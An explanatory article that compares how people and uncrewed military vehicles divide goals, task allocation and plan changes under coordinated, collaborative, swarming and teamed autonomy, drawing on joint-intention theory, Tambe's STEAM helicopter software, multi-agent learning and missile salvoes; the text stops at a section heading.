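# Coordinated, collaborative, swarming and teamed autonomy: how people and uncrewed military systems divide planning, execution and decisions

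## What do coordinated, collaborative, swarming and teamed autonomy mean?

Coordinated, collaborative, swarming and teamed autonomy are four ways of organising a group of uncrewed vehicles, and the people who direct it, for a mission. The vehicles can be aircraft, boats, submarines or ground robots. Unlike ordinary remote-controlled machines, they have onboard software that does part of a remote operator's work, such as holding a course or pointing a camera. In some systems the software also works out which vehicle should go where. Armed forces, companies and researchers use the four words to mean different things.

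Much of the military interest comes from manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T, or crewed-uncrewed teaming in newer sources), in which crewed and uncrewed systems carry out one mission together. Early forms already exist. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a study for the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, lists Gray Eagle drones that hunt alongside Apache helicopters, and Reaper drones that work with fighters in strikes where one aircraft senses and another shoots. The next step it describes is an uncrewed jet that flies as a wingman, managing its own flying, manoeuvring and sensors, while a pilot in another aircraft directs it when necessary. The US Air Force is pursuing this idea in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme.

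The drones air forces already have are piloted remotely, so they still need crews. Penney and colleagues estimate that one round-the-clock patrol takes roughly 200 people. It also needs a continuous high-bandwidth link to operators who are often a continent away. If the link fails, the drone may fly a triangular holding pattern until its fuel runs low and then return to base, which would be a serious weakness against an enemy with good jammers. If on-board software did more of the work and the person in charge were close by, a force would need fewer people and a less demanding link.

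The hoped-for gains are more aircraft for the money, less risk to crews and fewer operators per machine. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, spoke of getting "the quantity we need at a reasonable cost". Drones could go after the most dangerous threats while the pilot leading them stays back. One person could also control several vehicles at once, which Scharre (2015) argues in *Commanding the Swarm* means more combat power from the same number of people. These gains are forecasts, and even Penney and colleagues, whose institute exists to promote air power, call the cost advantage "perceived".

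### One small mission, many names

A small example mission shows how much the vocabularies differ. One crewed aircraft and three drones (A, B and C) must photograph three areas (1, 2 and 3). Each drone carries a camera and can reach any of the areas. The goal is a state of affairs in which all three areas have been photographed. A planning program would also need an objective, a quantity it can maximise in pursuit of that goal, such as the number of areas photographed minus a penalty for fuel burned.

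Shield AI, a defence company that builds autonomy software, defined the four terms in an interview. Robots collaborate when they work together towards a common goal, such as carrying a box between them. They coordinate when each adjusts its actions to fit what the others are trying to do, even if they are exploring different buildings. Teaming is coordination or collaboration within and across groups, and people in the field tend to use the word when humans take part. Swarming is coordination among a large number of robots, usually with simpler behaviour because large numbers are hard to manage. By these definitions, the three drones both collaborate and coordinate, and they team when the pilot is included, but they are too few to swarm. The company said it was building all of these, so the terms describe aspects of a system and can't be used to sort one product from another.

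Academic roboticists define these terms differently. In *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) complain that their field uses cooperation, coordination and collaboration interchangeably, and they propose nested definitions, illustrated with warehouse robots. Robots cooperate if each picks up a package at random without deliberately hindering the others. They coordinate if they also broadcast which package they intend to fetch, so that no two go for the same one. Robots that together lift a package too heavy for any one of them show "capability complementarity", the survey's term for achieving jointly what no member could achieve alone. Under these definitions, collaboration requires cooperation, coordination and capability complementarity together.

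By that test, drones A, B and C coordinate but do not collaborate, however well they divide the work, because any one of them could photograph any of the areas. They would collaborate if, for example, area 2 held a building that two cameras had to photograph from opposite sides at the same time.

Other papers disagree about whether machines that coordinate must share a goal. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a taxonomy of resilient multi-robot systems, defines coordination as keeping robots from interfering with each other by avoiding collisions and duplicate work, and says coordinating agents "need not share goals (though they often do)". Karam and colleagues (2026) treat coordination as part of cooperation, which they define as a non-adversarial intention to contribute to a shared goal "or a set of related tasks". That last phrase makes the disagreement smaller. Two unrelated flights that keep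 clear of each other over the same valley are coordinating under the 2021 definition, and might be under the 2026 one if "related" is read loosely. The papers also differ on collaboration. *Beyond Robustness* requires robots of different kinds with complementary abilities, whereas the robots in the 2026 paper's warehouse are identical.

Older documents add to the inconsistency in how these terms are used. *Tightly Coupled Cooperation Among Independent Agents*, a 2008 conference paper, uses "collaboration" only for robots on separate tasks that need no synchronisation, such as each mapping its own part of a building, and "cooperation" for tightly linked work. This is nearly the reverse of the 2026 survey's usage. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004), a glossary by a working group of US federal agencies, treats collaboration and cooperation as a single term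 and lists coordination under it, adding that a superior commonly coordinates the subordinates.

### When is a group a swarm, and when is it a team?

"Swarm" has the most elastic meaning of these terms. Haider and Schmidt (2022) wrote *Defining the Swarm* for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body in Germany, when NATO had no official definition. They described three groups that need one. Commanders who use a swarm care about what it can do and how a person controls it. Developers care about the software inside. Defenders under attack can see only a number of objects that seem to move together. Haider and Schmidt looked for what the three groups have in common and proposed that a swarm is "a formation of multiple entities, which display coordinated behaviour towards an objective". Under this definition, two entities can be a swarm, even if they are hundreds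 of kilometres apart.

This makes sense for a gunner on the ground, and Haider and Schmidt advise treating any vehicles that seem to operate together as a swarm until proven otherwise. But the definition also covers three drones flown by three remote pilots who talk to each other by radio. Haider and Schmidt accept that it leaves out how much a person controls, and would leave such matters to narrower terms like "autonomous swarm". *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* (2025), an academic article on military robotics, acknowledges the same range, from individually piloted robots to a self-organised collective, but reserves the word "swarm" for the self-organised end.

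Definitions of a swarm also differ on size. The Australian Defence Glossary, as quoted in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Swarming and Counterswarming*, refers to a "large mass" of autonomous systems and an "overwhelming effect". *Swarming and Counterswarming* objects that a flock of sheep can swarm to survive without being a plague. Definitions differ on goals too. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, adopted a working definition in which robots coordinate to carry out a goal collectively, while another Australian Army Research Centre text allows each member of a swarm to pursue its own goal. Drones A, B and C are therefore a swarm under the JAPCC definition and can be one under UNIDIR's, but they hardly fit the Australian glossary's.

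"Team" is difficult to apply for a different reason, because the word comes from the study of people. The glossary in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the main US scientific advisory body, defines a team as two or more people with assigned roles and a common, valued goal. Yet its definition of a teammate includes robots and even birds. It separately defines a human-AI team as having at least one person and one AI system. Read literally, these definitions mean that the three drones alone are not a team, but that they and the pilot together are a human-AI team. NIST's 2004 glossary lists "teammate/wingman" as a role for the human who works beside the machine, while Penney and colleagues used the term in 2022 for the machine.

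### The Mitchell Institute's framework

Penney and colleagues thought pilots and engineers were misunderstanding each other about autonomy, so they sorted the functions of an uncrewed aircraft by the jobs a combat pilot already knows. Core functions fly and navigate the aircraft. Mission functions manage sensors, weapons and tactics. Teaming functions let the aircraft work with other crewed or uncrewed aircraft by holding formation, sharing fuel and weapons status, and timing its actions to match theirs. The distinction between Core and Mission functions matters well beyond this framework, because mission autonomy, the software that turns a tactical instruction into actions, is separate from the software that keeps the vehicle in the air.

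Each category then gets a level from 1 to 5. Levels 1 to 3 are degrees of automation, level 4 is semi-autonomous and level 5 is autonomous. The important step is from level 3 to level 4, where most of the decision-making passes from person to machine. The study gives the example of an intercept in which a drone must turn in behind an enemy aircraft. If the enemy turns early, the geometry falls outside a level 3 drone's programmed limits and the drone flies straight on. A level 4 drone starts its own turn sooner or picks another tactic. Level 4 and 5 systems are less predictable, however, because they may respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

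An aircraft therefore has a profile of levels and no single score. In one notional case the study gives a drone level 4 for flying and navigating, level 2 for its mission and level 1 for teaming. In the photography mission such a drone would find its own way to area 2, need a good deal of help with the camera, and do little on its own to fit in with the other two. Different levels of teaming also look very different from the cockpit. A "missile truck" near the bottom keeps its place in formation and fires when the flight lead orders it to. A "smart wingman" near the top flies dynamic tactics, manages its own sensors, takes its own shots and may suggest manoeuvres to the pilot. (The authors also write that people will consent to any use of weapons, so "takes its own shots" presumably means after consent.)

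However, the framework is limited for comparing groups because its levels measure how much one aircraft does without help. Its Teaming category includes both a drone that obeys a pilot and a swarm whose members swap the lead among themselves. Two aircraft could therefore have the same Teaming level even if one takes its task from a person and the other negotiates it with its neighbours. The study's account of autonomy is also inconsistent. One passage links autonomy to machine learning, while in another, many fixed rules can interact in ways nobody can predict in practice. The second view is more useful here because machines can redivide work among themselves by fixed rules, without learning.

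Penney and colleagues say they did not intend the framework as a specification or a standard. None of the other vocabularies is a common standard either, and no agreed standard has turned up for the four terms together. The *swarm systems* page from DSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, calls drone swarming a debated term whose definition varies by organisation. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) report that each US service still uses its own frameworks, and warn that marketing will fill the gap left by the lack of a shared standard. Their complaint is consistent with the available evidence, though they are executives at Booz Allen and Shield AI and declare a commercial interest in the subject.

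### Four working definitions and four questions

From here on, the four terms have fixed meanings. In coordinated autonomy, machines keep their separate tasks compatible in time and space but need not share a goal, as in the 2021 taxonomy. In collaborative autonomy, machines share a goal and exchange information to divide or redivide the work among themselves. This definition is deliberately closer to Shield AI's usage than to the 2026 survey's, because drones that can take over each other's areas differ from drones that cannot, whether or not any task is too big for one drone.

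In swarming, the collective behaviour of many machines arises from their local interactions, without a central planner assigning each machine its task. Journalists and officials often call any large group of drones a swarm, and the text below marks that looser sense where it appears. In teamed autonomy, people and machines work as one team in which a person sets the goal and machines fill defined roles.

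The structures differ in who sets the goal, whether each member holds a representation of it, who allocates the tasks, and who may change the plan once the mission is under way. For a drone, a representation of the goal is data in its memory, such as a list of the three areas with those already photographed marked off. Whether identical lists amount to a joint commitment, like that between people who have promised each other to finish a job, is a separate question.

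Suppose drone B develops an engine fault and turns back before it reaches area 2. In a purely coordinated group, A and C finish areas 1 and 3 as planned, and area 2 stays unphotographed until a person or a planning program issues a new order. In a collaborative group, A and C still have area 2 on their lists, so they exchange messages and agree which of them will go. Members of a swarm have no list. If each follows a rule such as "move towards ground that no neighbour is covering", one of them will probably fly over area 2 without being assigned to it, but nobody can predict which one or when. Three drones are too few for a swarm, but the logic is the same for three hundred. In a team, the pilot learns of the fault and decides whether area 2 is still worth the fuel, perhaps after C has offered to take it.

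| Structure | Who sets the goal? | Does each member hold a representation of it? | Who allocates tasks? | Who may change the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | People, often a separate goal for each machine | Not necessarily; its own task and limits are enough | A person or planning program, often before launch | Whoever issued the tasks; a machine adjusts only its path or timing |
| Collaborative | A person, for the whole group | Yes | The machines, by exchanging information | The machines, within limits that a person has set |
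| Swarming | People, through the rules they give each member or a command to the whole group | Not necessarily; local rules are enough | Nobody; the division of work arises from the interactions | No explicit plan exists; a person can change the rules or the group command |
| Teamed | A person on the team | Yes, at least the part its role requires | The person, by giving out roles; machines fill in the detail | The person; machines propose changes, or make them within their roles |

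A real system can combine these structures, and most of the interesting ones probably will. The pilot may set the goal and make the final decision (teamed) while A, B and C divide the areas themselves (collaborative), and all of them may stay below a fixed altitude to avoid an unrelated flight (coordinated). Which term applies can also depend on the definition used, as with Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, an attack with more than a hundred drones. In Yamada and Schaefer's brief account, operators gave the drones their tasks and launched them, and autonomy handled navigation, timing and keeping the drones out of each other's way. If that is right, the attack was coordinated autonomy. Under the JAPCC definition it was also a swarm.

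### Four ways of commanding a group

The table doesn't show where the calculation happens. If "the machines" allocate the tasks, one drone could do the calculations for all three, or all three could share them. The four command models in Scharre's 2015 article add this distinction. He uses "swarm" in the looser sense, for groups under any of the four models.

Under centralized control, A, B and C report what they see to one planner, on the ground or in the crewed aircraft, which tasks each one individually. A planner with the whole picture can quickly reach an optimal or at least good-enough solution. The planner also needs enough bandwidth to collect the data and send orders, and detailed instructions can fail when the battlefield changes. Karam and colleagues add that the planner is a single point of failure.

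Hierarchical control puts squad leaders between the pilot and the other drones. Drone A might direct B and C while the pilot communicates only with A, and a force of thirty drones might have ten such squads. Scharre is a little ambivalent about this model, grouping it with centralized planning when he discusses speed and bandwidth, and with decentralized control when he praises decisions made close to the action. Both groupings can be right, depending on how much the squad leader may decide without asking.

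In coordination by consensus, the drones communicate with each other and converge on a solution by voting or by auction. In an auction, each drone might bid the resources it would need to reach an area, and the lowest bid wins. Scharre recommends this approach for groups whose members have only low-bandwidth links. The group has no central controller for an enemy to destroy or hijack, though an enemy could still take over individual drones.

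The last model, emergent coordination, can work without messages. Each machine reacts to what it perceives of the others, as birds do in a flock, or to changes the others have made in the environment, as termites do when they build, which biologists call stigmergy. Radio jamming does not affect a group that coordinates without radio. However, the group's behaviour is harder for the commander to predict, and the group may need many rounds of adjustment to reach a good solution, as ants do to find the shortest route to food.

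Scharre argues for these trade-offs mostly from analogy and gives no measurements. At the time, the Naval Postgraduate School was still working towards a mock air battle of fifty drones against fifty, and the thousand or so robots he mentions at Harvard were simple machines that made simple formations. He offers the D-Day paratroopers as a case of decentralized execution. The airdrop scattered them over Normandy, but they fought on in small groups that the Germans found very hard to counter. Those soldiers knew what the invasion was for, however, so they are better evidence for giving every member the goal, as collaborative autonomy does, than for relying on simple local rules.

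His list of factors that should guide the choice is more convincing, because it does not depend on the analogies. The factors include how much planners know before the mission, how fast the situation changes, how closely the members must work together, how reliable their links are, and how serious the consequences of a poor solution would be. A central planner will probably work best if areas 1, 2 and 3 are fixed points on a map and the radio works. But if the areas are moving convoys and the enemy is jamming the radio, the group could miss its photographs while waiting for a distant planner.

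A group can also combine these models, using different ones at different levels or switching between them over time. Scharre cites software agents for strategy games in which one layer handled squad tactics, another moved the squads and a third decided when to attack. He suggests that each layer could use a different model, with a human in the top layer. He thinks the best group would use bandwidth when it is available and fall back on decentralized decisions when it is not. In the three-drone example, a planner in the crewed aircraft could assign the areas at the start. If the drones lost contact with the pilot, A, B and C could renegotiate the areas among themselves. If they also lost contact with one another, each could finish its own area and keep clear of the others.

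## What does it take for a team to share a goal?

Drones A, B and C can each have the same list of three areas to photograph and still fail as a team. Suppose cloud covers area 2. Drone A detects the cloud first, removes area 2 from its own list and flies home. This is reasonable, because its camera can't photograph the ground through cloud. But B and C still have area 2 on their lists, and may leave it to A or fly there to check. Each drone had the goal of getting all three areas photographed, but A could drop part of its goal without changing B's or C's.

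People say that a group "shares a goal" both when its members merely have identical individual goals, as here, and when they have something stronger, such as a common objective. With a common objective, all the drones maximise the same score, such as the group's photographed areas minus its fuel penalty. A second drone over area 2 would then use fuel without adding a photographed area, so the group scores higher if it divides the work sensibly. However, the score includes no instruction to report the cloud. Ideal optimisers would send a report whenever doing so would raise the expected score, but a designer or a learning process has to work out when that is.

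Under a joint commitment, A may not drop area 2 until it has made sure that B and C know about the cloud.

### The convoy and the duty to tell

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), the standard account of joint commitment, contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and rules, but they would not usually be called a team. In the convoy, a leader guides a follower until the follower recognises his way home. Both intend to make the trip this way, and each knows that the other does.

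These matching intentions are too weak to hold the convoy together. The leader may realise that he doesn't know the way and speed off. The follower may recognise a street and pull over to enjoy the scenery. Considerate drivers can get separated too. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on. Even if neither driver misreads the other, each may worry that the other will misread him.

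Treating the pair as one agent that keeps its goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible does not fix the definition either. The pair would have to keep the goal until they mutually believed this, meaning that each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. But a driver who privately finds that the goal is impossible has to give it up at once, while the definition requires both drivers to keep it until they mutually believe it is impossible.

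Levesque and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker from each member. In the version that later software used, a group has a joint persistent goal *p* when three conditions hold:

- The members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that they all want *p* to become true.
- Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds *p* as a weak goal.

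A member holds *p* as a weak goal if *p* is still its ordinary goal, or if it has privately discovered that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and now aims to make that discovery mutually believed. When A detects the cloud, it loses the ordinary goal of photographing area 2 but must still tell B and C.

Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint commitment gives each member an individual commitment to the shared goal *p*, which the member may not drop merely because it suspects its partner has given up. They argue that this persistence is rational because a member working on a hopeless task can count on its partner to tell it so. If members quit at the first doubt, the joint effort would fail. Because the commitment is to the whole result, a member does not have to do its part in all circumstances. For example, someone who learns that his partner can't lift the other end of a piano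 may reasonably decide not to lift his own.

In the drone example, the cloud makes it impossible to photograph all three areas. Under a strict reading of the definition, the whole joint commitment therefore ends once everyone knows this. The drones then need a new goal, such as photographing areas 1 and 3, but the definition does not provide one.

It also assumes that members can always reach the right mutual belief, a large assumption that Levesque and colleagues state openly. Radio makes that doubtful. A reports the cloud, but doesn't know that B received the report until B acknowledges it. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge that too, and so on without end. If any message can go missing, no finite number of messages produces full mutual belief.

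Teams can often manage with less. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) describes a general who finds an enemy force too strong for her own troops. She sets traps along its line of retreat, leaves a soldier behind to brief a second general who is due the next day, and moves on. A false message then convinces her that the enemy has captured the second general. In fact he arrives, learns about the traps, and attacks, and the traps stop the retreating enemy. The two generals won jointly, although they never both believed in the joint plan at the same time.

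The generals had "action-stamped" common belief. Each member of a group needs to believe in the plan only when it acts for the group. At that moment it must also believe that the others will believe in the plan when they act, and so on to any depth. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that this is, in a sense, necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. Actions that must happen simultaneously still require full common belief, so it is harder to coordinate two drones that photograph a building from opposite sides at the same instant than two that photograph different areas an hour apart. Messages also still have to get through, as the second general's briefing did. Members can hold false beliefs after they have acted, as the first general did.

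### Plans that mesh and members that help

Team members with a duty to report can still get in each other's way. Drones B and C could be jointly committed to photographing area 2 and still plan to enter the same narrow valley from opposite ends at the same height. Two other accounts of acting together address this problem more directly.

Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists three features of what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls shared cooperative activity: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Each participant intends the joint activity, and intends it to come about through individual subplans that mesh. Subplans mesh if the participants can carry them all out together, even if they differ in detail. B and C may approach from different directions and use different camera settings,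 but they can't occupy the same stretch of valley at the same time. Commitment to mutual support means that if B's view is poor and C can see a gap in the cloud, C tells B where the gap is.

SharedPlans, a theory by the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, uses similar ideas to describe planning. It relies on an attitude called "intending that". C can't intend to take B's photograph, since that is B's action, but C can intend that B succeed, which gives C a reason to help. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) summarises what a full SharedPlan requires. The members mutually believe that they all intend the group to do the action, and they agree on a recipe, meaning the steps to take. For each step, some member or subgroup has a complete plan. The others need not know the plan's details, but they must believe that it exists and intend that it work.

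Teams in the field rarely have a full SharedPlan, so the theory also covers partial ones. The recipe may have gaps, or a step may have nobody to do it. In the second case, members intend that somebody take the step, which may lead one of them to volunteer or to persuade another. The joint persistent goal had no such provision when cloud made the original goal impossible.

The theories use different terms but overlap. Levesque and colleagues also derive some helping behaviour: a member that has finished its part but sees its partner struggling will want to redo that part so that the whole task succeeds. The theories differ in how much reasoning they need. Under a joint persistent goal, A reports finishing area 1 because the definition requires it. Under SharedPlans, as Tambe points out, A would have to work out that the group has a next step and that the others can't begin it without knowing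 that area 1 is done. That takes more computation, but A can use the same reasoning to work out what else the others need to know.

### Helicopter teams that broke down

Tambe had practical reasons to care about such differences. His group at the University of Southern California built software pilots for a military training simulator. In one type of mission, a company of up to eight attack helicopters flew to a holding point, sent one or two scouts ahead to inspect the battle position, and then moved up to attack. Each pilot had its own hierarchy of actions and some hand-written coordination plans, such as one that made a scout report when it had finished. This approach worked for two or three helicopters but failed repeatedly in exercises in 1995 and 1996, which involved more helicopters and more complex missions.

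One commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another run, the only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In a different run, a scout that was the only survivor of its company still inspected the battle position and then waited for the others. One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off without them. Another destroyed an enemy vehicle but didn't report it, so the company planned a needless detour around it.

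Most of these pilots acted reasonably by their own plans, since a scout should report to its company and the company should wait for its scout. But the plans did not represent the mission as something the company was doing together, so no pilot could work out that the joint task had failed. At first the programmers patched each failure as it appeared, but they had no way to predict the next one.

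STEAM, Tambe's general model of teamwork, added about 300 rules, none specific to helicopters. Before a team action, the leader asks for commitments and repeats the request if the team does not establish the joint commitment in time. Nobody starts until everyone has committed. Each pilot keeps a private memory and its own copy of a "team state", which represents the team's mutual beliefs. If a pilot's private memory contains a fact that ends the team action and the team state does not, the pilot generates a message. For example, a pilot that spots a tank on the route tells the others to abandon the flight plan and gives the tank's position so that they can evade it together.

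Other rules connect the team action to individual roles. An AND combination fails if any role fails, while an OR combination needs only one role to succeed. A role can also depend on another role. Scouting the battle position is an AND combination of the scouting role and the waiting company's role, so if the scout crashes, the company can infer that the action has failed and look for a substitute. The substitute must be able to perform the role and must not already hold another that the team can't spare. If nobody qualifies, the team goes home together instead of waiting forever.

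A team that reports everything can swamp its own radio, and in a hostile area each transmission is also a risk. STEAM therefore compares two expected values. Let *B* be the benefit of ending a team action properly, *c* the cost of a message, τ the probability that teammates don't already know the fact, and *M* the cost of the mistake if they don't. Sending the message is worth *B* − *c*, and staying silent is worth *B* − τ*M*. A pilot therefore sends the message only if

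τ*M* > *c*.

Suppose the penalty is 2 points for sending a message and 10 for a wasted flight to area 2. If B is flying beside A and has probably detected the same cloud, τ might be 0.1. The expected loss from silence is then 1 point, so A stays quiet. If B is behind a ridge and τ is 0.9, the expected loss is 9 and A reports the cloud. STEAM used only rough values (low, medium and high), and the programmers supplied the penalties. Its pilots did not announce waypoints in clear weather, when everyone could see them. They did report enemy tanks, even if teammates had probably seen them, because the penalty for leaving a teammate unaware was high.

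When a pilot isn't sure that an event ends the task, the condition also has to account for the nuisance of a false alarm, *N*. It becomes δτ*M* > *c* + (1 − δ)*N*, where δ is the probability that the event does end the task. When δ is low, the pilot can send a milder warning instead of calling off the action.

Tambe argues that this selective communication need not break the joint commitment, because the team is committed to reaching mutual belief, which doesn't always require a message. That is fair when teammates probably know already. It's less convincing when a pilot stays silent because the mistake would do little harm. The others may then never find out, so the team gives up some of its guarantee of mutual belief to reduce radio traffic.

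To test the rule, Tambe compared balanced teams that followed it with "cautious" teams that always communicated and "reckless" teams that sent messages only about serious mistakes. With four attack helicopters under six sets of conditions, including poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages, the balanced and cautious teams completed every mission. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced team, and with more than six helicopters it could no longer run in real time on its single workstation. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a transport scenario, a reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, but it failed when Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the meeting point.

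All 283 rules in the final count also worked unchanged for the transport missions, but only 38 per cent were reused in simulated football, partly because the players could not reliably recognise a failed pass. As evidence of overall performance, Tambe cites about ten military exercises that expert pilots reviewed favourably. He reports that STEAM dealt with all nine of his sample breakdowns, but gives no success rates for the old and new software over repeated missions. The results are good evidence that general teamwork rules can replace many special cases in simulation. They are weaker evidence that this would work over real radios, because STEAM's calculation of whether a message is worth sending assumes that it will arrive.

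### One reward for everyone

Drones can also learn to work together without being given rules for teamwork. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, they try out actions over many simulated missions and all receive the same reward after each one, such as one point per photographed area. Because the reward is shared, no drone can gain at another's expense. The learning process may find a division of work, or even a set of signals, that no programmer thought of.

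However, a shared reward doesn't show who earned it. If A photographs area 1 and B photographs area 2 while C circles uselessly, all three receive two points, and the learning algorithm makes C more likely to circle again. If C photographs area 3 perfectly in the next mission, but A's camera jams and B crashes, C receives only one point. On this evidence, circling looks better than photography. Researchers call the task of working out each member's contribution the credit assignment problem. Many more missions can average out such accidents, but the noise grows with group size.

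A common remedy, the difference reward, gives each drone the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that drone. This seems right for the first mission, where A and B would each get one point and C would get nothing. It works less well if A photographs area 1 while B and C both photograph area 2. The team would still have scored two without B or without C, so both get zero, although the team needed one of them there. The reward also requires calculating what would have happened without each drone, which is easy in a simulator and much harder in a real mission.

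Even a single machine can maximise its expected reward and still miss its goal. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, computed the best policy for a simulated robot that had to cross a grid from corner to corner. The robot earned 2 points at the far corner and lost 1 whenever it moved towards a wall, and its steering sent it the wrong way 60 per cent of the time. Rewards were also discounted by a tenth per step, so the 2 points, at least 32 moves away, were worth less than 0.1 at the start. The best policy kept the robot near its starting corner because it risked collisions in the narrow passages. Three drones with a shared reward like this could all follow the best policy and never photograph area 3.

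Drones with a learned policy may well report cloud if their training missions included it and reporting it raised the score. Otherwise, they have no general rule to fall back on. STEAM's advantage is that programmers did not have to foresee every situation in which a pilot should tell its team something, though they still had to specify which facts would end each team action.

### Can a machine be committed?

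These theories of beliefs, goals and commitments were meant for machines as well as people. They can seem ill-suited to drones, which don't have intentions in the sense that drivers do. But *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) presents its principles as specifications for artificial agents that also approximate a theory of human action. Tambe likewise treats teamwork theories as "a specification for agent design", rather than as something for a machine to prove theorems with.

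An engineer can use the theory as a specification without settling whether drones have minds. "A believes that area 2 is under cloud" means that drone A's private memory contains that fact. "A is committed to telling the others" means that A keeps trying to report the fact until its copy of the team state includes it. The engineer can then simulate cloud over area 2 in a thousand different missions and count how often A leaves without reporting it. A commander can use that count to decide whether to rely on A.

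The specification loses some of the theory. A few hundred rules cannot represent an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, so a single entry in the team state stands in for all of them. If a message goes missing, A's copy of the team state may show a mutual belief that does not exist. The specification also leaves out obligation. According to *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, several accounts hold that agreements and the obligations they create distinguish a group activity from a sum of individual ones. On such accounts, B could reproach A for leaving without a word. Drones cannot owe each other anything in that sense, so "joint commitment" between them refers only to reliable behaviour.

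### What the pilot and the drones need to know about each other

When a person joins the team, the goal exists in two different forms. The drones have a list of areas and a score, while the pilot has a purpose, such as finding out whether a convoy has crossed a bridge in area 2. The pilot may never have entered that purpose into any computer. The drones could meet their goal by taking a sharp photograph of the wrong end of the bridge, which would be useless to the pilot.

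Psychologists study this as shared mental models, which the National Academies define as a consistent understanding, across teammates, of how systems work. A shared mental model can cover the equipment, the task, the way the team works together and the teammates themselves. For the photography mission, the pilot should know which areas the drones count as done, what would make them give up on one, and how heavily their score penalises fuel use. Otherwise a drone that skips area 2 to save fuel will look broken. The drones need the pilot's priorities and a way to test whether a photograph is useful, such as "both ends of the bridge visible". The pilot and drones need to agree only where one side's decisions depend on the other's.

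Whether they agree is hard to measure. Researchers usually compare questionnaires from individual team members, but a drone can't fill one in. An experimenter can compare the pilot's prediction of what B will do next with what B does, but this doesn't test whether B can predict what the pilot will do.

Coactive Design, a method developed by the roboticist Matthew Johnson, starts from how people and machines depend on each other rather than how much a machine can do alone. Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, applied it to a Marine Corps project to team Marines with air and ground robots on reconnaissance. The method breaks a task into the smallest capacities needed to perform it, then examines how the person and the machines could support each other in each capacity. The resulting requirements fall into three groups: observability, predictability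 and directability. Observability means that teammates can see each other's relevant status. Predictability means that they can anticipate each other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means that each can influence what the other does.

In the photography mission, a designer might separate taking the picture, judging its sharpness and deciding whether it shows the bridge. Drone B can take the picture, and B or the pilot could judge its sharpness, but perhaps only the pilot can recognise the bridge. B must therefore send at least a small image while it is still close enough to try again. A designer who asked only whether B could photograph area 2 by itself might have had B keep all its images until after landing. Each extra image takes some of the pilot's attention, which limits how many drones one person can direct. Zach argues that such tables also reveal alternative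 ways to divide a task, so that the team can switch if one fails. In his thesis, he presents this as design reasoning and a list of requirements, not as the result of a field trial.

The duty to tell also applies to the pilot. Suppose headquarters reports the bridge destroyed, so nobody needs area 2 any more. In the theory, the drones can hold their goal relative to a reason, here that the pilot still wants the photographs. Once everyone mutually believes that the reason has gone, they may all drop the goal. If the pilot forgets to tell the drones, or jamming blocks the message, all three will keep risking themselves for photographs that nobody wants, even though they are working as designed. Levesque and colleagues mention in a footnote that an expiry date can serve as a reason for ending a commitment. If the pilot and the drones agree before take-off that the photographs are worthless after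 14:00, they can all drop the goal at that time without a message, provided their clocks agree.

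## How can machines work side by side without agreeing on anything?

Clocks can replace many other messages too. Suppose drones A, B and C must fly through the same narrow valley. If they enter at 13:00, 13:02 and 13:04 and fly at the same speed, they will stay two minutes apart. None of them needs a radio or any information about the other two. A planner could instead send them through together at heights of 200, 300 and 400 metres. If the drones were attacking something, the planner could also give each one a different target.

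These are all forms of coordinated autonomy, and they separate machines by time, space or target. In the simplest designs, the separation cannot change after launch. Other designs let a machine adjust its place by watching the one ahead, or use a central program to compute routes for the whole group.

### A fixed order of targets

Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, has been in service for more than 20 years. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from *The Economist*, describes how aircraft can fire it in salvoes, with the first missile attacking the highest-priority target, the second the next-highest, and so on. The article calls this one of the simplest swarms, in the looser sense of the word, because the order only stops the missiles from all choosing the same target.

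Each missile carries software that recognises targets in detailed images from its radar. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a mode for targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight, in which the missile searches a pre-programmed area and strikes vehicles inside a designated "kill box". A crew could therefore also separate the missiles in space by giving each one a different box. A 2006 briefing to the Precision Strike Association gave limits of three missiles per salvo and 12 per jet.

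The evidence for the priority order is weaker than the evidence for the search. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) lists "fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement" as one of three modes, which is compatible with a priority order but doesn't establish one. The *Economist* article doesn't explain how the second missile recognises the second target. If each missile ranks whatever its own radar detects, two missiles that detect different vehicles could rank targets differently and still attack the same one.

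Even a perfect order can't correct a miss, because the other missiles are already heading for other targets. If three missiles each have an 80 per cent chance of destroying their own target, the most important target survives one salvo in five, however well the other two missiles do. MBDA has described to FlightGlobal a concept in which four networked missiles share data, treat one that stops transmitting as lost, and reallocate the targets so that the most important one is still hit. By the definitions used here, those missiles would be collaborating.

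### A queue that depends on sight

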